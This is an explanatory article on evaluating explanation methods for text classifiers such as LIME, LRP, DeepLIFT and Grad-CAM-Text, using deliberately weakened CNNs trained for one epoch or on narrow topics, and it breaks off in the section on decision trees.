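# Testing explanation methods for text classifiers against a deliberately weakened model

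## Text classifiers, explanations of their decisions, and why a worse model is useful

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort product reviews into positive and negative (sentiment analysis), or abstracts of scientific articles into subjects such as computer science, mathematics and physics. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose decisions depend on thousands of numerical weights that a reader cannot interpret. An explanation method lists the words or phrases in an input text that were most responsible for a classifier's prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods and need a way to decide which to trust. One option is a model-comparison test, in which the experimenter trains two classifiers, deliberately makes one worse, and checks whether the explanations reveal which one it is. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni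 (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, ran such a test with one classifier whose training was stopped early and another trained only on narrow topics.

### How a convolutional network classifies a text

The classifiers in that study are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a design that began in computer vision. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) describes a simple four-step version for text that became the standard in later work.

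The first is embedding, in which the network replaces every word with a vector, a list of numbers that places words of similar use close together. Kim used vectors of 300 numbers that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Similar use is a loose guide to meaning, and the word nearest to "bad" in these vectors is "good". When Kim let training on a sentiment task adjust the vectors, the nearest word became "terrible".

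Next come the filters. A filter is a set of weights that slides along the text and scores every window of *h* neighbouring words. For the window that starts at word *i*, the score is

*c*ᵢ = *f*(**w** · **x**ᵢ + *b*)

where **x**ᵢ is the string of word vectors in the window, **w** the filter's weights, *b* a constant, and *f* a simple function that typically sets negative values to zero. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, took such scores apart word by word. In a network for reviews of electronic products, the phrase that one filter scored highest was "poorly designed junk", at 7.31; "poorly" contributed 5.47 of this, "designed" 0.97 and "junk" 0.87.

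Max pooling then keeps only each filter's highest score in the text. Kim's network had 100 filters for each of three window lengths, so it reduced a text of any length to 300 numbers. The output layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

Jacovi and colleagues found it roughly right, but too simple, to say that filters detect phrases and pooling picks out the relevant ones. A phrase that doesn't produce any filter's highest score has no influence on the decision. Many phrases that do produce a highest score also matter little, because they did so only for lack of a stronger phrase in the text. When the researchers set the low values among these highest scores to zero, which removed about 44 percent of the highest scores, performance on movie reviews rose slightly. A single filter can also respond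 to several unrelated families of phrases. So even in a small network, where every step of the computation can be inspected, the list of top-scoring phrases does not show how much each one counted. An extra layer between pooling and output, as in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's networks, makes it harder still to work out which class a filter favours.

### Training and its failures

To train a network, an engineer runs it on labelled examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct labels. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. After each epoch, the engineer measures the loss on a validation set, which is a set of examples held back from training, and usually ends training once that loss no longer falls. A classifier trained to this point on broad data is a well-trained model.

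Training can fall short in more than one way. Underfitting means stopping or limiting training before the model has learned the patterns in its data. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and its test data. For example, a classifier trained only on reviews of novels may learn to classify them well but still do badly on reviews of saucepans.

Macro F1 is the usual measure of the damage. Suppose a test set holds 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and the classifier labels 90 of the 200 as positive, 80 of them correctly. For the positive class, its precision, the share of its positive labels that are correct, is 80/90, or 0.89, and its recall, the share of positive reviews it found, is 80/100, or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.84. The same calculation for the negative class gives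 0.86. Macro F1 is the average over the classes, here 0.85, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

### How explanation methods score words

An explanation method gives each word or phrase an attribution, a number for its importance to the prediction. Fragments that support the predicted class are called evidence, and those that count against it are called counter-evidence. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a film review that opens by praising Steve Martin as one of the funniest men alive and then pans the film. The classifier wrongly predicted that the review was positive. The evidence included "funniest" and "hilarious", and "disappointment" ranked high among the counter-evidence, so a reader can see how the mistake came about.

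Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. LIME perturbs the text by making many copies with random words removed (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000), runs the classifier on each copy, and records the probability of the class in question. It then fits a linear model that gives each word a coefficient and estimates the probability by adding up the coefficients of the words present. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. Each copy's weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original text and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The coefficients serve as attributions, positive for evidence for the class and negative for evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is strongly non-linear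 even close to the text, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

Arras, Horn and colleagues first applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016). LRP starts with the score for a class, before softmax, and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed in the forward pass. If three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1 to a neuron whose relevance is 8, they receive 6, 4 and −2, which also add up to 8. At the pooling step, all the relevance goes to the phrase whose value was selected. A small constant in the denominator keeps the shares from becoming extremely large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A word's attribution is the sum of the relevance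 assigned to the numbers in its vector. Since each layer preserves the total, the attributions of all the words add up to the original score.

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also passes credit backwards, but it divides up the difference between the network's output on the actual input and its output on a neutral reference input. The contributions must add up to that difference. The method was designed to deal with saturation. Suppose a review contains two strong words of praise, either of which is enough to push the score to its ceiling. Deleting or slightly changing one of them leaves the score the same, so methods that rely on small changes or single deletions credit neither word. DeepLIFT credits both, because it compares the review with a reference that contains neither. The results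 depend a good deal on the choice of reference, and what is neutral depends on the problem. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used word vectors of all zeros.

Gradient methods measure how much the class score would change if one input number changed by a tiny amount. Sensitivity analysis, the version that Arras and colleagues tested, squares this quantity, so every attribution is positive and evidence looks the same as counter-evidence. Multiplying the gradient by the input restores the sign. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original LRP rules, leaving aside the stabilising constant, give this same product up to a scaling factor, so gradient methods and LRP overlap. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's Grad-CAM-Text, which they adapted from a method for images, applies the gradient further up the network. It multiplies each pooled filter value by the positive part of its gradient and assigns the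 result to every word in the phrase that the filter selected.

### Why explanations are hard to check

The methods disagree. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni print a review, apparently of kitchen tongs, that begins "OK but not what I wanted". Their classifier rated it positive with a probability of 0.514. LIME's top three pieces of evidence for that rating were "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps", and its counter-evidence included "not". LRP's top three pieces of evidence were "are", "not" and "6". The results may differ partly because LIME removes a word wherever it occurs, while LRP scores each occurrence separately. Still, a reader cannot tell from the two lists which one describes the classifier better.

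LIME's list looks more sensible, but that does not show that it is more faithful to the model. The experimenter can read each word's contribution off the weights of a linear classifier, but nobody has an independent record of what a neural network used, so a strange explanation may come from a bad explanation method or a bad model. For this reason, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni object to scoring explanations by their overlap with words that human experts picked. A mismatch can also arise because the model is inaccurate or reaches its answers differently from a person. Nguyen likewise points out that faithful explanations of weak classifiers need not match intuition.

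Ribeiro and colleagues found a case of this kind. Their classifier for newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism was 94 percent accurate on held-out data, yet LIME's explanation consisted largely of words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A count in the training data gave convincing evidence that the odd explanation was due to the model rather than LIME. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier could easily exploit it. Most explanations do not come with such a count.

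Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation looks to a person, from faithfulness, how accurately it reports what the model used. The "Posting" explanation was probably faithful but not at all plausible. The reverse is easy to produce by highlighting every emotional adjective in a review without consulting the classifier. The result would often look plausible but would be faithful only by luck.

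### Automatic tests and tests with people

The most common automatic test of faithfulness is word deletion. If a method has found the words that mattered, deleting them in order of importance should quickly make the prediction worse. Arras and colleagues tried this on a CNN that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics. Accuracy fell fastest when they deleted words in the order given by LRP, more slowly with sensitivity analysis, and slowest with random deletion. In posts that the network had misclassified, they also deleted the words that LRP scored as the strongest evidence against the true class. Accuracy rose, as one would expect if those words had caused the errors.

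Nguyen measured the switching point, which is the share of a text's words that must be deleted before the predicted class changes. This measure needs no correct labels. For a neural network on movie reviews, the switching point was 68 percent with random deletion, 20 percent with LIME on 500 samples, and under 7 percent with LIME on 5,000 samples or with a plain gradient. The test clearly separates informative rankings from random ones. It also shows that the same method can do well or badly depending on how it is run.

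The numbers are much less useful for comparing classifiers. On newsgroup posts, the same type of network changed its prediction only after 26 percent of the words were deleted, using LIME with 5,000 samples. That is about four times the share for movie reviews, perhaps because a few strong words determine the sentiment of a review while the evidence for a topic is spread more widely. Predictions made with high confidence also take more deletions to overturn. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), Arras, Horn and colleagues rule out comparing models by their deletion curves, since removing the same words may affect two classifiers very differently. Deletion also produces text nobody would write. Jacovi and colleagues found that unnatural word combinations can produce filter scores well above those of real phrases, so some of the effect of deletion may come from the unnatural text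 rather than the lost evidence.

Tests with people measure whether an explanation is useful to its reader. Nguyen showed crowdworkers texts with the top words highlighted and had them guess the classifier's output, including where the classifier was wrong. The results correlated only moderately with the deletion measures, and other factors also influenced the workers' guesses. Such experiments are slow and expensive, as Schlegel and colleagues point out, because every new method needs new participants. They can also end up measuring plausibility, since people may prefer an explanation that matches their own view of the text. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, reviewed 29 explanation methods and still found it unclear how to use the existing metrics in practice to compare them.

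### A right answer to check against

Training a second, worse classifier lets the experimenter ask a question with a known answer, which most tests of explanation methods lack. She still does not know which words either model used, but she knows which model is worse, because she weakened it herself and measured both on the same test data. She can then choose a text that both models put in the same class, show a person each model's explanation, and ask which model looks more reasonable. If people pick the better model more often with a method's explanations than with a baseline of randomly chosen words, the method's explanations carry real information about the models. (A related group of tests uses no human judges and compares a trained network's attributions with those of an untrained one.) The experimenter knows only which model is better, so she cannot check whether an explanation is right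 about individual words. When people fail to pick the better model, the method may be at fault, but so may the participants, or the two models may have relied on much the same words.

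## The case for the test: a good explanation should let people pick the better model

People read explanations largely to decide whether to rely on a classifier. If a method's explanations are good enough for that purpose, someone who sees them for two classifiers should usually be able to tell which will do better. Ribeiro and colleagues made this argument when they introduced LIME, and supported it with two experiments in which simulated or real users chose between classifiers. In the same year, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues ran a similar test on images in *Grad-CAM* (2016).

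Held-out data come from the same collection as the training examples and share its quirks, so accuracy on them can hide a model's flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the class to be predicted. A classifier that relies on the ID will do well on the held-out patients and badly on new ones. A doctor who sees "patient ID" at the top of an explanation will spot the problem, because she knows that an ID number has no medical meaning. But the explanation must be faithful, or it might omit the ID, and it must be short and clear enough for her to notice the ID. Asking people to choose between models tests both properties at once.

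### A simulated user and ten artificial features

The first experiment used 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, labelled positive or negative. From each collection, Ribeiro and colleagues kept 400 reviews for the final test and divided the other 1,600 into 1,280 for training and 320 for validation. They then added ten artificial features, which worked like meaningless extra words. In the training and validation data, each feature occurred in 10 percent of the reviews of one class and 20 percent of the other. In the test data, it occurred in 10 percent of both. About two thirds of the training reviews with a given feature therefore belonged to the same class, so the feature could help a classifier predict the label in the training data but not in the test data.

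On these data, the researchers trained random forests, classifiers in which many decision trees (here 30) vote on the class. They trained pairs of forests until they had two whose validation accuracy was within 0.1 percent and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 percent. One forest therefore classified at least 20 more of the 400 test reviews correctly than the other. But both classified the same number of the 320 validation reviews correctly, so an engineer who saw only the validation scores would have to guess which forest was better.

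The simulated user is a fixed procedure. It receives explanations of at most ten words each for a few validation reviews and marks every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then decides which predictions to trust across the whole validation set. With LIME, it distrusts a prediction if removing the marked features from the linear approximation changes the predicted class. Suppose the approximation gives a review a 0.58 probability of being positive, and a marked feature accounts for 0.12 of that. Without the feature the probability is 0.46, so the prediction becomes negative and the user distrusts it. The user then chooses the forest with fewer distrusted predictions. The choice is correct if that forest also has the higher test accuracy.

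Over 800 runs, LIME led to the correct choice more often than a greedy method, which removes the words that contribute most to a prediction until the prediction changes. Part of this lead may come from the rules of the simulation. The greedy method doesn't score words, so the simulated user distrusted every prediction whose explanation contained a marked feature, however little the feature mattered. A third method, which takes gradients of a global approximation to the classifier, did only slightly better than random. It had done well at deciding which individual predictions to trust, with F1 scores above 0.8, so success at that task does not guarantee success at choosing a model.

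This experiment is a fairly clean test of faithfulness because the simulated user looks only for the artificial features and gives an explanation no credit for looking sensible. But the simulated user recognises those features with certainty, which no real reader could do. LIME's success shows that its lists contained features the forests had wrongly relied on, but not that a person would have noticed anything wrong with them.

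### Choosing which documents to show

A reader has time for only a few explanations and can miss a fault if they are poorly chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore designed submodular pick, a procedure that looks for a small set of documents that covers the words the classifier uses most.

The procedure first runs LIME on every document and records the size of each word's coefficient, ignoring its sign. If *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of the coefficient of word *j* in document *i*, the word's overall importance is

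*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set of documents is the sum of *I*ⱼ over all the words in their explanations, counting each word once. Finding the best set is intractable for large collections, so the procedure adds one document at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the maximum coverage.

Suppose there are three documents and the reader has time for two. In the first, "Posting" has a coefficient of 0.36 and "Host" 0.15. In the second, they have 0.45 and 0.10. The third document's explanation contains only "God", at 0.16. Adding each word's coefficients across the documents and taking the square root gives an importance of 0.9 for "Posting", 0.5 for "Host" and 0.4 for "God". The first and second documents each contain words with a total importance of 1.4, so the procedure picks one of them first. The other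 would then add no new words, so the procedure picks the third document next, even though its coefficients have the smallest total.

In the simulation, LIME with submodular pick did better than every other combination, and its lead over LIME with randomly picked reviews was largest when the user saw only a few reviews. In a student seminar report, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations* (2018), Grassal reads the published curves as showing that submodular pick has a clear benefit below about 20 reviews, and that random selection also works well above that number.

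### People choose between two newsgroup classifiers

For the test with people, Ribeiro and colleagues reused the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism in which the word "Posting" revealed the class. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two classes, on the raw posts. They trained a second SVM on the same posts after removing by hand many of the words that would not help classify other text. To test which classifier had learned more about religion, they collected 819 web pages about each topic from a web directory and curated lists.

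| Training data | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The raw classifier was barely useful on the web pages, where guessing would score 50 percent. The ranking was reversed on the held-out posts because they contained the same giveaways as the training posts. *LIME*, a web page about the method, describes one such word, which occurs in almost 20 percent of the held-out posts but only twice in the Christianity class.

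The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew the basics about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents with the two classifiers' explanations, of at most six words each, side by side, and was then asked which classifier would perform better in the real world. The researchers randomised the order of the documents and the side on which each classifier appeared. A hundred people took part in each of four conditions, which combined explanations from either LIME or the greedy method with documents chosen by either submodular or random pick. For this experiment, submodular pick alternated between the two classifiers' explanations when choosing documents.

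Ribeiro and colleagues present the success rates in a bar chart. Grassal puts the highest, for LIME with submodular pick, at 90 percent. With 100 participants, the standard error of that figure is about 3 percentage points, so guessing can't plausibly explain it. People did well in the other three conditions too. LIME beat the greedy method under both ways of picking documents, and submodular pick greatly improved both methods' results.

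The size of that improvement is easy to understand, because a random selection can miss the telltale words. If "Posting" was as common in the documents shown as in the training posts (22 percent), the chance that six random documents all lacked it was 0.78⁶, or about 23 percent. An unlucky sample could easily contain fewer of the other giveaways too, such as "Host" and the names of frequent posters. The success rate therefore depends on both the explanation method and the selection of documents, so comparing explanation methods requires holding the selection constant.

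A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the explanations were faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten workers explanations of the raw classifier and asked them to mark words that it should not use. They removed each worker's words, retrained the classifier, and showed each of the ten new versions to five workers. After a third round there were 250 classifiers. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. The workers had never heard of the web pages, yet accuracy on those pages rose, by 20 percent on average according to Grassal. If LIME had listed odd-looking words that the classifier did not use, removing them would have changed little. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. With submodular pick, they removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of the workers had chosen 174 of these.

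As a test of explanation methods, the choice between the two SVMs had several gaps, including the lack of a random baseline. The classifiers were assigned to sides at random, so a participant with no information would be right half the time. But participants also saw the documents and which class each highlighted word supported, and they could have used an obvious misclassification as a clue. Showing randomly chosen words with the same documents and predictions would have revealed how much such clues contributed. Here the clues probably would have misled people, since the raw classifier made fewer mistakes on newsgroup posts, so they are unlikely to account for the result.

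The study also had no condition in which people saw the documents without any explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems. This suggests that the explanations made the difference, though the two studies differed in too many ways to compare directly.

A more serious limit is that all the participants judged the same two classifiers. The standard error measures variation between people, not between pairs of models. This pair was also favourable to the test, because the researchers had made the better classifier by deleting words that a person could see were irrelevant. The two therefore differed in the kind of word that participants could spot. A classifier that is worse because it trained for too short a time, or on too few topics, may be harder to identify.

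### Grad-CAM's trust test on images

Selvaraju and colleagues compared two networks without giving either an obvious fault. Their method, Grad-CAM, explains an image classifier by looking at its last convolutional layer, where each filter produces a small map of how strongly it responds at each position in the image. For a given class, Grad-CAM weights filter *k* by the average gradient of the class score *y* over the *Z* positions of its map *A*ₖ:

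αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero. This produces a coarse heat map of the regions that support the class, 14 by 14 cells in the networks tested. Guided Backpropagation, an older method, produces a much sharper picture by passing a modified gradient back to the individual pixels, but the picture is almost the same whichever class it is meant to explain. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two to get a picture that is sharp and specific to the class.

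For the trust test, the researchers further trained two networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs of everyday objects. VGG-16 was better, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. This measure is higher when a network ranks images that contain an object above those that do not. The test was stricter than the newsgroup test because it used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so participants could not pick the better network by its answers.

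The researchers showed 54 Mechanical Turk workers the name of the object and one picture from each network, made with the same explanation method. The workers then compared the networks' reliability. A score of +2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, +1 that it was slightly more reliable, and 0 that the two were equally reliable. Negative scores favoured AlexNet. The average score was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

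Workers therefore preferred the better network with both methods, and somewhat more strongly with the new one. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) conclude, in a short version of the paper also titled *Grad-CAM*, that people judged VGG-16 "clearly more reliable" with Guided Grad-CAM. That is too strong, since 1.27 is much nearer to "slightly" than to "clearly". Neither version gives a standard error for the averages, so it is hard to know whether the 0.27 difference between the methods would appear again with other workers. The averages also don't show how many people were right. The average would be 1.00 if everyone chose "slightly more reliable", but also if three quarters chose +2 and one quarter chose −2.

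Independent evidence supports Guided Grad-CAM's higher rating. Selvaraju and colleagues covered up patches of 2,510 images, measured how much the class score changed, and compared the results with each method's pictures. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. So the method people rated higher was also more faithful by this measure, although with only two methods to rank, the two measures would agree half the time by chance.

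In another experiment, the researchers took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a picture explaining one of them, and asked workers which it was. Workers were right 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with Guided Backpropagation, when guessing would give 50 percent. People apparently couldn't tell from the Guided Backpropagation pictures which object the network was being asked to find. Yet the same method produced an average rating of 1.00 in favour of VGG-16. Workers may therefore have picked the better network for reasons that had little to do with the evidence for the particular prediction.

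Workers may have been judging the general look of the pictures. AlexNet and VGG-16 have different architectures, so an explanation method may produce cleaner or more detailed pictures for one than for the other, and people may take a cleaner picture as a sign of a better network. Comparing two networks with the same architecture would have largely removed this problem. A baseline of random heat maps would not isolate this effect, because it would remove the difference in style along with the explanation. A better control would keep each network's style but explain the wrong object. If workers still preferred VGG-16, their preference would not be evidence that they had understood its reasons.

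### Noticing a poor model without labels

The practical case for the test holds regardless of the details of these experiments. A company that wants to use a classifier on new material often has no labelled examples of it, and can measure accuracy only on the old material. As the newsgroup classifiers show, choosing the model with the higher accuracy there can mean choosing the wrong one. Even when labels exist, accuracy may be the wrong measure. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, an engineer choosing between two models for recommending articles might prefer the less accurate one because it relies less on features of clickbait, which attracts clicks but may drive readers away in the long run.

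Explanations can also help when there is no second model for comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people with a background in machine learning ten of its predictions, two of them wrong because of the snow. Before seeing explanations, ten people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Unlike the newsgroup test, this one included a measurement without explanations, though the participants may have grown more suspicious just from answering the same questions twice.

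Selvaraju and colleagues found an unintended fault in a network they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82 percent accuracy on the test images. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, without increasing the number of images per class, the retrained network reached 90 percent on a more balanced test set. The labelled test images had already exposed the weakness, and the heat maps helped the researchers find its cause.

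Instead of reading explanations, an engineer can label a small sample and count each classifier's mistakes, which sometimes takes little work. The two newsgroup classifiers were 57.3 and 69.0 percent accurate on web pages. If their errors are unrelated, labelling about 55 pages gives her roughly a 90 percent chance of picking the better one. If they tend to fail on the same pages, she needs fewer. LIME's readers did about as well with six documents and no labels, but almost anyone can sort 55 web pages about religion in an afternoon. Explanations matter more when labelling requires a specialist, as it does with medical records, or when the texts the classifier will handle have not been written yet. In those cases, an engineer may have no other way to tell that her model is poor.

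## Building the weaker classifier: one epoch of training, or narrow topics

Ribeiro and colleagues made their better newsgroup classifier by deleting irrelevant words by hand, so the two models differed in a way that a reader could spot. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni instead weakened their models through training, by stopping one after a single epoch and giving the other only a narrow set of topics. Both faults can easily arise in practice, since an engineer may run out of computing time or have labelled examples from only a narrow part of the material her classifier will have to handle.

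### Two datasets and one network

The study used two collections of English texts. One of them, Amazon Review Polarity, contains product reviews labelled positive or negative. The researchers randomly drew 100,000 of these reviews for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The test set has 50,039 negative reviews and 49,961 positive ones.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni built the other dataset themselves from ArXiv, an online archive of scientific articles. They collected abstracts filed under computer science, mathematics or physics and dropped any that belonged to more than one of these subjects, so every remaining abstract had a single correct label. They list 6,000 abstracts for training, 1,500 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The last figure must be per class, because their appendix reports results on 10,000 test abstracts from each subject, or 30,000 in all. The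 other two figures are probably per class as well, which would make 18,000 abstracts for training and 4,500 for validation, but the paper does not specify this.

All the models are convolutional networks of the same design, so a difference in architecture could not reveal which is weaker, as it may have done in the trust test on images. Each word is represented by a vector of 200 numbers from GloVe, a published set of word vectors, which stay fixed during training. The network has 50 filters for each of three window lengths (two, three and four words), so pooling reduces a text to 150 numbers. These pass through a middle layer of 150 units to the output layer and softmax. Assuming each filter and unit has one constant, training adjusts about 113,000 weights: 90,150 in the filters, 22,650 in the middle layer and a few hundred in the output layer.

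The researchers wrote the networks in Keras, a programming library, and trained them with Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights. They do not report the learning rate, the random seeds or the batch size (the number of examples the network processes between adjustments), so anyone who wants to repeat the study exactly needs their published code. The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms lists that code as *CNNAnalysis*, a Python project that depends on Keras 2.2.4.

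### Stopping after one epoch

On the Amazon reviews, the well-trained model's validation loss settled after eight epochs. The researchers trained the weakened model for only one. On the test reviews, the well-trained model reached a macro F1 of 0.90, with about 10,000 errors, compared with 0.81 and about 19,000 errors for the one-epoch model.

The one-epoch model had still seen every training review once. With batches of 32 examples, it would have adjusted its weights 3,125 times. Its precision and recall are 0.81 or 0.82 for both classes, so it does not favor positive or negative. Its weights are less well adjusted, and it may count neutral words slightly too much and telling phrases slightly too little, but it has no fault that a person could name, such as relying on "Posting".

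The researchers trained one pair of models per dataset. Networks that start from different seeds differ somewhat even after equally long training, so a single pair cannot separate the effect of seven further epochs from ordinary variation between runs. Someone repeating the study could give both models the same starting point by saving a copy of the network after its first epoch and then training it to the eighth. It would also help to include a pair of equally good models that differ only in seed, to show how often people prefer one model when neither is better.

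### Training on narrow topics

For the ArXiv abstracts, the researchers weakened the model by training it on only one subtopic from each subject: Computation and Language for computer science, Dynamical Systems for mathematics, and Quantum Physics for physics. They then tested it on abstracts from the whole of each subject. The weakened model had as many training examples as the well-trained one, so a shortage of data cannot explain its weaker performance.

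The validation examples came from the same three subtopics, so the validation loss did not reveal the distribution shift. On the full test set, macro F1 was 0.85 for the narrow model and 0.94 for the well-trained one. The gap of 0.09 is the same as for the Amazon models, but the errors are much less evenly spread.

| Class | Precision, well-trained | Recall, well-trained | Precision, narrow | Recall, narrow |
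|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Physics | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The narrow model is almost always right when it labels an abstract as computer science, but it misses about a quarter of the computer science abstracts. It finds nearly all the mathematics abstracts, but a quarter of those it labels as mathematics belong to other subjects. It assigned 12,506 of the 30,000 test abstracts to mathematics, compared with 10,203 for the well-trained model.

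These figures show that the model labelled most of the computer science abstracts it missed as mathematics. Of the 12,506 abstracts it labelled mathematics, about 9,400 were mathematics, so some 3,100 came from the other two subjects. The model missed only about 1,200 physics abstracts in total. Even if it labelled all of those mathematics, the other 1,900 or so must have been computer science, out of about 2,600 that it missed in that subject.

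This is probably because Computation and Language is an unusual part of computer science. Its abstracts are about translation, parsing and corpora, while those on algorithms or logic contain theorems, bounds and graphs. To a model whose only computer science examples were language papers, an abstract on graph algorithms may look more like Dynamical Systems than computer science. This fault is more specific than the one-epoch model's, and an expert might be able to recognise it.

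### Nine ways to pick the evidence

The researchers compared nine explanation methods, including two random baselines. Methods marked (W) pick single words, and those marked (N) pick n-grams, which are phrases of neighbouring words. The phrases are two, three or four words long to match the filters, and punctuation marks count as words. The table shows what each method picked as the best evidence for the positive rating of the kitchen tongs review.

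| Method | Top evidence for "positive" |
|---|---|
| Random (W) | "not", "wanted", "'d" |
| Random (N) | "didn't", "be ok", "could actually cook" |
| LIME (W) | "comfortably", "wanted", "helps" |
| LRP (W) | "are", "not", "6" |
| LRP (N) | "are hard, not", "about 6″ between", "not what I wanted" |
| DeepLIFT (W) | "are", "not", "6" |
| DeepLIFT (N) | "are hard, not", "about 6″ between", "not what I wanted" |
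| Grad-CAM-Text (N) | "comfortably in my hand", "I wanted: These", ". The tips open" |
| Decision trees (N) | "imagined. The tips" |

The phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT are the researchers' own extension. These versions score every phrase of two to four words in the text by adding up the relevance of its words. Adding a word with positive relevance always raises the total, so long phrases tend to score highest, and all three LRP phrases in the table have the maximum length of four.

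LRP and DeepLIFT give nearly the same explanations. In three of the four examples in the appendix, their word-level versions select the same five pieces of evidence in the same order, and in the fourth they differ by one word. This is probably because DeepLIFT's all-zero reference input leaves little to subtract. The study therefore effectively compares about four kinds of explanation with chance.

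Jacovi and colleagues had proposed an explanation method for text CNNs, but it works only when a single linear layer follows the pooling step. These networks have an extra layer there, so the researchers developed two methods of their own, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees.

#### Grad-CAM-Text

Max pooling leaves each filter with one value, which comes from one phrase. Grad-CAM-Text first works out how much each filter supports the class in question. If *v*ₖ is the value of filter *k* after pooling and *FC*ⱼ is the score for class *j* before softmax, the effect of the filter is

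*E*ⱼₖ = |max(∂*FC*ⱼ/∂*v*ₖ, 0)| × *v*ₖ

A filter that pushes the score down has a negative derivative and gets zero. The method then gives each word *w* the total effect of all the filters whose selected phrase *N*ₖ contains it:

*E*ⱼ(*w*) = Σₖ *E*ⱼₖ, taken over every *k* for which *w* is in *N*ₖ

Finally, it scores each selected phrase by adding up the values of its words, and picks the highest-scoring phrases that do not overlap. To find counter-evidence, it replaces max with min in the formula, which keeps only the filters that lower the score, and then takes the absolute value to make the results positive.

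Suppose three filters respond to the tongs review. The first selects "comfortably in my hand", with a value of 2.0 and a derivative of 0.3, so its effect is 0.6. The second selects "fit comfortably", with a value of 1.0 and a derivative of 0.2, so its effect is 0.2. The third selects "not what I wanted", with a value of 3.0 and a derivative of −0.4, so its effect as evidence is zero. "Comfortably" belongs to the first two phrases, so it gets 0.8, while "in", "my" and "hand" get 0.6 each and "fit" gets 0.2. The longer phrase scores 2.6 and the shorter one 1.0. They overlap, so the method keeps only "comfortably in my hand". As counter-evidence, "not what I wanted" gets 1.2 for each of its four words and scores 4.8.

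This calculation counts a filter's effect once for every word in its phrase, so Grad-CAM-Text also favours long phrases. Its result for the real review matches the made-up numbers, with "not what I wanted" as the strongest counter-evidence. LRP (N) listed the same phrase as evidence for the positive rating, so at least one of the two methods must be misleading about how that phrase affected the network.

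#### Decision trees

The other new method replaces the layers after pooling with decision trees that imitate them and are easier to follow. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which here compares one of the 150 filter values with a threshold. The researchers trained one tree per class to predict whether the network would choose that class, using the network's own predictions on the training texts as the correct answers.

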